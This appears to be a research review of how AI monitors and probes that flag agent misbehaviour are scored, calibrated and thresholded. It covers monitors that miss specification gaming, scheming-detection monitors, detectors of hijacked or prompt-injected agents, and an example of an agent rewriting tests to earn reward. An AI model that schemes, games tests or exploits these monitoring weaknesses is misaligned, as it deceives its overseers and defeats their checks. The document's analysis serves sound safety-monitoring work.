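Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as a monitor on up to 153,581 labelled examples. After training on insecure code, its miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 59% to zero with a false-positive rate of 3%, which gives an AUROC of 0.985. But the same monitor missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in code.

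Another version, trained on sycophancy in question answering, had a low miss rate on almost every kind of misbehaviour, but its false-positive rate was between 64% and 93%. Even if it had missed nothing, its AUROC would have been only 0.54 to 0.68. Most of the fall in misses therefore came from flagging almost everything.

Training on all the data lowered false alarms overall but raised the miss rate on one test of specification gaming from 49% to 70%. The miss rate alone doesn't show whether the monitor became worse at recognising these cases or just applied a higher threshold for flagging them. A score for each transcript would help to distinguish the two, because raising the threshold increases misses without changing AUROC.

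In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that reads an agent's messages and commands, but not its private reasoning, and writes a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Scheming here means that an agent deceives people about its actions while pursuing a goal they wouldn't approve of. The researchers improved the monitor's prompt rather than its weights, using 2,000 artificial transcripts that other models wrote from a description of scheming.

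The researchers tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments, half of them with a secret harmful task. Programs checked whether the agent had completed the harmful task, so the labels didn't depend on another judge. The researchers left out the roughly 49% of attempts that failed, so the test doesn't measure how well monitors detect them.

The main measure was partial AUROC at false-positive rates below 20%, on which a perfect monitor scores 0.2 and a monitor that guesses scores 0.02. A monitor could do well on this measure and catch little at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best prompt from a simple search performed about as well on the test transcripts as one from much heavier automated optimisation. Further optimisation led to overfitting on the artificial transcripts.

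Storf and colleagues assigned a score of 5 whenever the monitor refused or wrote no valid score. This default is harmless if rare, but it treats a missing judgment as moderate suspicion.

### Which measures the studies report

In the table, "before" means the original Qwen model for Agnihotri and Kapoor's trained judge, the judges before RL or without a probe for Radharapu and colleagues, and the monitor with a basic prompt for Storf and colleagues. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency at each level of the score. Neither monitor study reports a measure of calibration.

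| Study | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Reliability diagram or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Before and after | Before and after | Before and after | Accuracy of answers scored above 0.9, after |
| Radharapu and colleagues | Before and after | Used as training loss | Before and after | Before and after |
| Raj and colleagues | – | – | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | – | – | – | Accuracy at each margin, before |
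| Yang and colleagues | – | – | – | – |
| Storf and colleagues | Partial AUROC, before and after | – | – | – |

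## What a monitor's score means in use

Whether miscalibration does harm depends on how people use the scores. A team with time to review 1% of transcripts needs only the order in which the scores rank them, but other uses also depend on the scores' values.

| Use of the score | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Review the highest-scoring 1% | The order near the top |
| Keep false alarms below a set rate | The order, and a threshold set on innocent transcripts like those in use |
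| Raise an alarm when expected harm exceeds the cost of a review | The probability near the threshold |
| Estimate how many transcripts contain misbehaviour | The average probability |
| Combine several monitors | Each monitor's odds |
| Reward or penalise another model | The differences between scores |

AUROC is a weak guide even to the first two uses. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on language model activations. One probe, which predicted whether an agent would follow instructions an attacker had planted in its data, had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. Gao then treated ten attempts at the same task as one case and set a threshold meant to give false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

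### False-alarm limits

A team can set a false-alarm limit even if the monitor's scores aren't probabilities. It scores transcripts that it knows to be innocent and sets the threshold at a level that few of them exceed. Gao calculates how many transcripts the team needs. If more than 5% of all innocent transcripts score above some level, the chance that m independent ones all score at or below it is less than 0.95^m, which drops below 5% at m = 59. A team that uses the highest of 59 innocent scores as its threshold can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. A limit of 1% at the same confidence takes 299 innocent transcripts.

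The limit also must apply to the right unit. If a monitor checks an innocent agent ten times during a task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about 40% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that flags the calls in which an agent leaks information. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. That may be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but not if each flag stops the agent. With a stricter threshold set per episode, the probe caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

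### The threshold for an alarm

The earlier rule for flagging scaled the losses from a false alarm and a missed case so that they added up to 1. With unscaled costs of F for a false alarm and M for a missed case, flagging a transcript that has probability p of containing misbehaviour is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

A team usually knows how long a review takes and how much harm it would prevent. If a review takes R hours whether or not the transcript is innocent, and unreviewed misbehaviour does harm equivalent to H hours of work, a review is worthwhile when pH > R, or p > R/H. This is the same rule as p > F / (F + M), because a false alarm wastes F = R hours and a missed case loses M = H − R, the harm minus the review time saved. If a review takes one hour and misbehaviour takes 100 hours to put right, the threshold is 0.01.

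For this comparison, the score has to be an accurate probability only near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, a score of 0.4 that should have been 0.2 makes no difference, because the team reviews the transcript either way.

The sum of calibrated scores estimates how many transcripts contain misbehaviour, but the number of scores above a threshold does not. If 1,000 transcripts each score 0.3, the sum is 300, but no score is above 0.5. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) measured an error of this kind. It recalibrated LLM judges to predict workers' average ratings, and the share of predictions that were 7 or higher was typically wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Recalibrating the judges to predict the probability of a rating of at least 7 reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 points. A constant prediction did about as well, so an accurate total is no evidence that a judge distinguishes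 between cases.

### Combining monitors

Suppose monitor A reads an agent's commands and monitor B reads its messages. If their errors are independent among bad transcripts and among benign ones, Bayes' rule gives

combined odds = odds from A × odds from B / base odds,

where the base odds are those of a random transcript. In a balanced set, the base odds are 1. Two scores of 0.9 then give odds of 9 × 9 = 81, a probability of 0.988.

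Combining two monitors' scores can rank cases wrongly if one monitor is overconfident, even though each monitor alone ranks them as well as before. For example, A is the earlier monitor after RL, and B is a second monitor that we assume is calibrated. A score of 0.99 from A meant a probability of 0.905, and a score of 0.6 meant 0.563.

| | Score from A | Score from B | Combined score | Correct probability |
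|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript X | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Transcript Y | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

X gets the higher combined score although Y is much more likely to be bad. Recalibrating A before combining the scores would rank Y above X, but recalibrating only the combined score could not, because an order-preserving map leaves X above Y.

Real monitors often make the same mistakes, so multiplying their odds counts some evidence twice. More flexible ways of combining them can learn these overlaps but need more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) combined up to seven judges on four benchmarks. The most flexible method gave every pattern of verdicts its own probability. Simpler methods, such as weighting each judge by the log-odds of its accuracy, had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically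 clear in 11. On artificial labels that depended on the combination of six verdicts, the most flexible method did better once it had enough labels.

### Scores as rewards

When a monitor's score is part of another model's reward, the differences between scores decide which behaviour training favours. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for passing a test and loses points equal to the monitor's score. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time and gets a score of 0.1, for an average reward of 0.5. An attempt that rewrites the test always passes and gets a score of 0.7, for a reward of 0.3, so training favours the honest attempt. Another monitor might give the same two attempts 0.1 and 0.3. It ranks them in the same order, but rewriting the test now earns 0.7, so training favours that instead.

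GRPO cancels an error in the monitor's score that is the same for every attempt at a task, as Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggested, but not an error in the score gap between honest and dishonest attempts.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often test monitors on sets with far more misbehaviour than they expect in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in agents' behaviour. In the test sets that contained both positive and negative cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were positive.

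Bayes' rule shows how to correct a score for a new base rate. The odds that a transcript with score s is bad are

(share of bad transcripts with score s / share of benign transcripts with score s) × base odds.

The ratio in brackets doesn't depend on how common bad transcripts are, provided that bad and benign transcripts each look the same as before. Only the base odds change, so

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

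On a balanced test set, where the base odds of a bad transcript are 1 to 1, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that a transcript is bad are 9 to 1. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad in use, the base odds fall to 1 to 999, and the odds for that score fall by the same factor, to 9 to 999. The corrected probability that the transcript is bad is about 0.9%.

The correction assumes that the original score was calibrated. After RL, the same monitor gave its top group a score of 0.99, which is odds of 99. The correction divides those odds by 999, which gives a probability of 9%. But only about 90% of that group was bad in the balanced set, so the true probability in use is about 0.9%. The table applies the test results to a million transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad.

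| Score after RL | Bad | Benign | Corrected score | Actual share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 760 | 79,920 | 9.0% | 0.94% |
| 0.6 | 180 | 139,860 | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 779,220 | 0.001% | 0.008% |

In the balanced set, the top score was off by less than 0.09, but the odds it implied were about ten times too high. Multiplying by the new base odds preserves that tenfold error. When the probabilities are small, the error in the probability is almost tenfold too.

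The corrected score of 9% is above the earlier threshold of 0.01 (1%), so the team reviews the whole top group. The review takes 80,680 hours and prevents 76,000 hours of harm. If the team had used the true probability of 0.94%, it would have skipped the review and been better off by 4,680 hours.

Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of low base rates on detectors of hijacked agents. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 used a threshold that caught 80% of attacks in its training data. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, with about 12 false alerts for every true one. An LLM monitor had a higher AUROC, 0.930, but under its standard decision rule and at the same base rate, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct.

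*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were right on a dataset where 87% of the agents' attempts had failed. If only 1% of attempts failed and the detector's true and false positive rates stayed the same, Bayes' rule implies that only about 5% to 13% of its flags would be right.

The mix of benign cases can change as well as the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied the share of benign sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. No correction based only on the attack rate would account for that variation.

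### The case for caring only about discrimination

A developer might accept all of this and still choose monitors by discrimination alone, because an order-preserving function applied to the scores after training can repair calibration but not ranking. If retraining improves the ranking and spoils the calibration, the developer should keep the new version and recalibrate it. This worked in the earlier RL example.

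Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, argues that "Discrimination is the hard part. Calibration is the fixable part." In tests of 21 classifiers on 30 tasks with tabular data, recalibration reduced the log loss of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method that was badly calibrated, by 12.6%. Two other studies support the main point. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, found that recalibrating 15 models that process medical images often improved their calibration substantially without changing AUROC. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, recalibrated LLM judges' quality ratings with 17 methods. Fourteen brought the ratings significantly closer to human ones, while the typical rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494.

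Even a decision that depends on how bad each kind of error is may not need calibrated scores, because a developer can try several thresholds on labelled cases and keep the best. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* tested this with a model that chooses between named options. A program accepted the model's confident answers and passed the rest to a person, aiming for 10% errors among the accepted answers. With a single threshold on the original scores, the program accepted 6.9% of answers. After the scores were recalibrated separately for each type of question, it accepted 46.3%. It accepted almost as many, 45.4%, with the original scores and a separate threshold for each type.

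This argument is strong when a team has plenty of labelled cases, expects new cases to resemble them and checks its thresholds after every update. Teams that monitor for rare misbehaviour often don't meet these conditions.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T.

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases that the judge wasn't trained on.

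Platt scaling, which Agnihotri and Kapoor used, has two numbers:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

Changing b in Platt scaling shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so it can correct scores that are all too high. The base-rate correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b equal to the logarithm of the ratio of new to old base odds. If the base rate changes from 50% to 1 in 1,000, b is −6.9. Temperature scaling can't make either correction because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

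Isotonic regression, the method behind CORP, assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It can fit almost any shape, but needs more data. The table shows the three methods applied to the monitor after RL.

| Score after RL | Observed share bad | Temperature (T = 1.91) | Platt (a = 0.52, b = −0.08) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.905 |
| 0.6 | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
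| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.071 |

Any of these makes the base-rate correction far more accurate. Platt scaling lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.911. Correcting that for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 1.0%, close to the actual 0.94%.

Isotonic regression exactly matches the observed shares because it is fitted to the same cases that define them. It may do worse on new cases. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recalibrated the combined scores of several LLM judges and found that isotonic regression overfitted when there were few distinct scores. Platt scaling was the most reliable default. Temperature scaling couldn't correct the lopsided errors that came from adding up the judges' log-odds.

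Isotonic regression also creates ties. Manokhin claims to prove that a map that never reverses the order leaves AUROC unchanged, but the proof leaves out ties. In the CORP example with six cases, giving the same score to two cases that were in the wrong order raised AUROC from 0.889 to 0.944. On new cases, ties can lower it. In Manokhin's own results, a method based on isotonic regression lowered AUROC by 0.6% to 0.7% for three classifiers.

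Ties matter most to a team that reviews only the top 1% of transcripts. If isotonic regression gives 3% of transcripts the same highest score, the team can't use the corrected scores to choose which third to open. The team can solve this by keeping both scores, using the original to rank transcripts and the corrected one as the probability.

A map can also move scores closer together without making them equal. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct LLM judges that graded diagnoses more strictly than doctors. The correction removed the average difference between the judges' and doctors' scores, but raised the judges' scores towards a fixed maximum of 5, which narrowed their range.

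Recalibration can worsen a classifier's predictions when they are already fairly well calibrated. Manokhin found that it raised the log loss of one such classifier, the tree-based method CatBoost, by 2.1%. However, Manokhin fitted the corrections on the classifiers' own training data, which may have made the corrections worse.

### How many labels recalibration needs

Studies of recalibration report small label budgets, usually between 10 and a few hundred.

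- For each type of question in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, temperature scaling was close to its best result with 10 labels. Platt scaling needed about 20 and isotonic regression about 80.
- *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled answers to mathematics questions already reduced ECE substantially.
- Subasic and colleagues added labels one at a time or in small batches. Stopping at 100 labels typically left the error about 9% above the lowest it reached during the run, and stopping at 200 left it 5% to 6% above. For methods that fit all the labels at once, going from 10% to 100% of the available labels reduced the error by only 4.3%.
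- Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 100 labels with 1,500. A straight-line correction had an average error of 0.36 points on a 1–5 scale with either number. A small neural network's error fell from 0.34 to 0.32. Morandi simulated the judge and used GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones.

These numbers count only the labels used to fit the correction. Zhu, Xie and Rao fitted their combinations of judges with 20 to 800 labels, but they also used 100 to 300 to rank the judges and the same number again to choose between methods. On one benchmark, fitting with 50 labels therefore took 650 labels in total, not counting any for a final test.

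The studies also dealt with ratings, preferences and right or wrong answers rather than rare misbehaviour. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, 100 random transcripts will probably contain no bad ones, in which case no method can learn from them how bad transcripts score. Finding 20 bad ones would take about 20,000 labels. Even then, the estimated share of bad transcripts would have a standard error of about 22% of its value.

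Labelling the highest-scoring transcripts first takes far fewer labels. In the example with a million transcripts, the team would find one bad transcript for every 106 it labelled in the top group, so finding 20 would take about 2,100 labels. But the team couldn't tell from these labels how much misbehaviour the monitor misses, and in the lowest group only one transcript in 13,000 is bad.

A developer can stage misbehaviour to get more positive cases, recalibrate on a balanced set, and then correct for the base rate. This works only if staged misbehaviour gets the same scores as real misbehaviour. The developer also has to know the real base rate, and a tenfold error in it makes the corrected probabilities wrong by a factor of about ten.

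A false-alarm limit is easier to set. When misbehaviour is this rare, nearly every random transcript contains none, so a team can find 299 such transcripts with very little labelling. The team then knows how many false alarms to expect, but not whether the misbehaviour it catches is worth the time spent on false alarms.

### When the cases change

A correction describes how scores and labels were related in the cases used to fit it. According to Morandi, applying it to new cases assumes that the labelled cases come from the same population as the new ones, and that neither the judge nor the labellers have changed since.

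*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* tested the first assumption on 33 versions of its model. Fitting a separate temperature for each type of question reduced calibration error for 31 of them when the test cases were a random part of the same data, but for only 21 when the test cases came from a dataset not used in the fitting.

A single correction can fail even without change over time if different kinds of case need different corrections. In the same study, the model was overconfident on questions with at least 11 options and underconfident on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall ECE was only 0.073. Applying one temperature to all questions raised it to 0.173. Subasic and colleagues found that no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark whose grading criteria differ from case to case.

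A threshold set to limit false alarms can also miss its target when the cases change. In Gao's test with planted instructions, two thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% of cases produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate as high as the first less than 0.2% of the time.

Ranking can also fail on new kinds of cases. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, which records agents attempting tasks in simulated workplaces. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo alone. Discrimination measured on one kind of case is therefore no more reliable on another than calibration is, and recalibration can't restore it once it is lost.

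### Old thresholds and lost distinctions

Retraining a monitor can change how many transcripts reach an alarm threshold, even if the transcripts stay the same. Suppose a team raises an alarm at any score of 0.95 or higher. Before RL, the monitor's highest score was 0.9, so it raised no alarms. After RL, 420 of the 1,000 test transcripts score 0.99, and all set off an alarm. Only about 90% of these transcripts are bad, almost the same share as among those that scored 0.9 before RL.

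Changing how a confidence score is computed can also change how many answers pass a fixed threshold. The model in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports two kinds of confidence, which rank its answers about equally well. On the same answers, 69% of which were right, one averaged 0.72 and the other 0.47. A program that accepts answers scoring above 0.6 would therefore accept very different numbers of them depending on which score it used.

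A team can handle both problems by resetting the threshold after every change to the monitor. This requires new labels, or at least new scores for the old labelled transcripts. If the team recalibrates the new scores instead, it can keep a threshold of 0.01 as long as the costs stay the same.

Recalibration can't restore distinctions like those lost in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, because two transcripts with the same score will still share a score afterwards.

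Some distinctions may remain elsewhere in the model, as they did in the answer probabilities of Damani and colleagues' RLVR model. A developer who stores the log-odds behind each score, rather than a rounded number such as 1.00, can still use these distinctions for ranking and recalibration.
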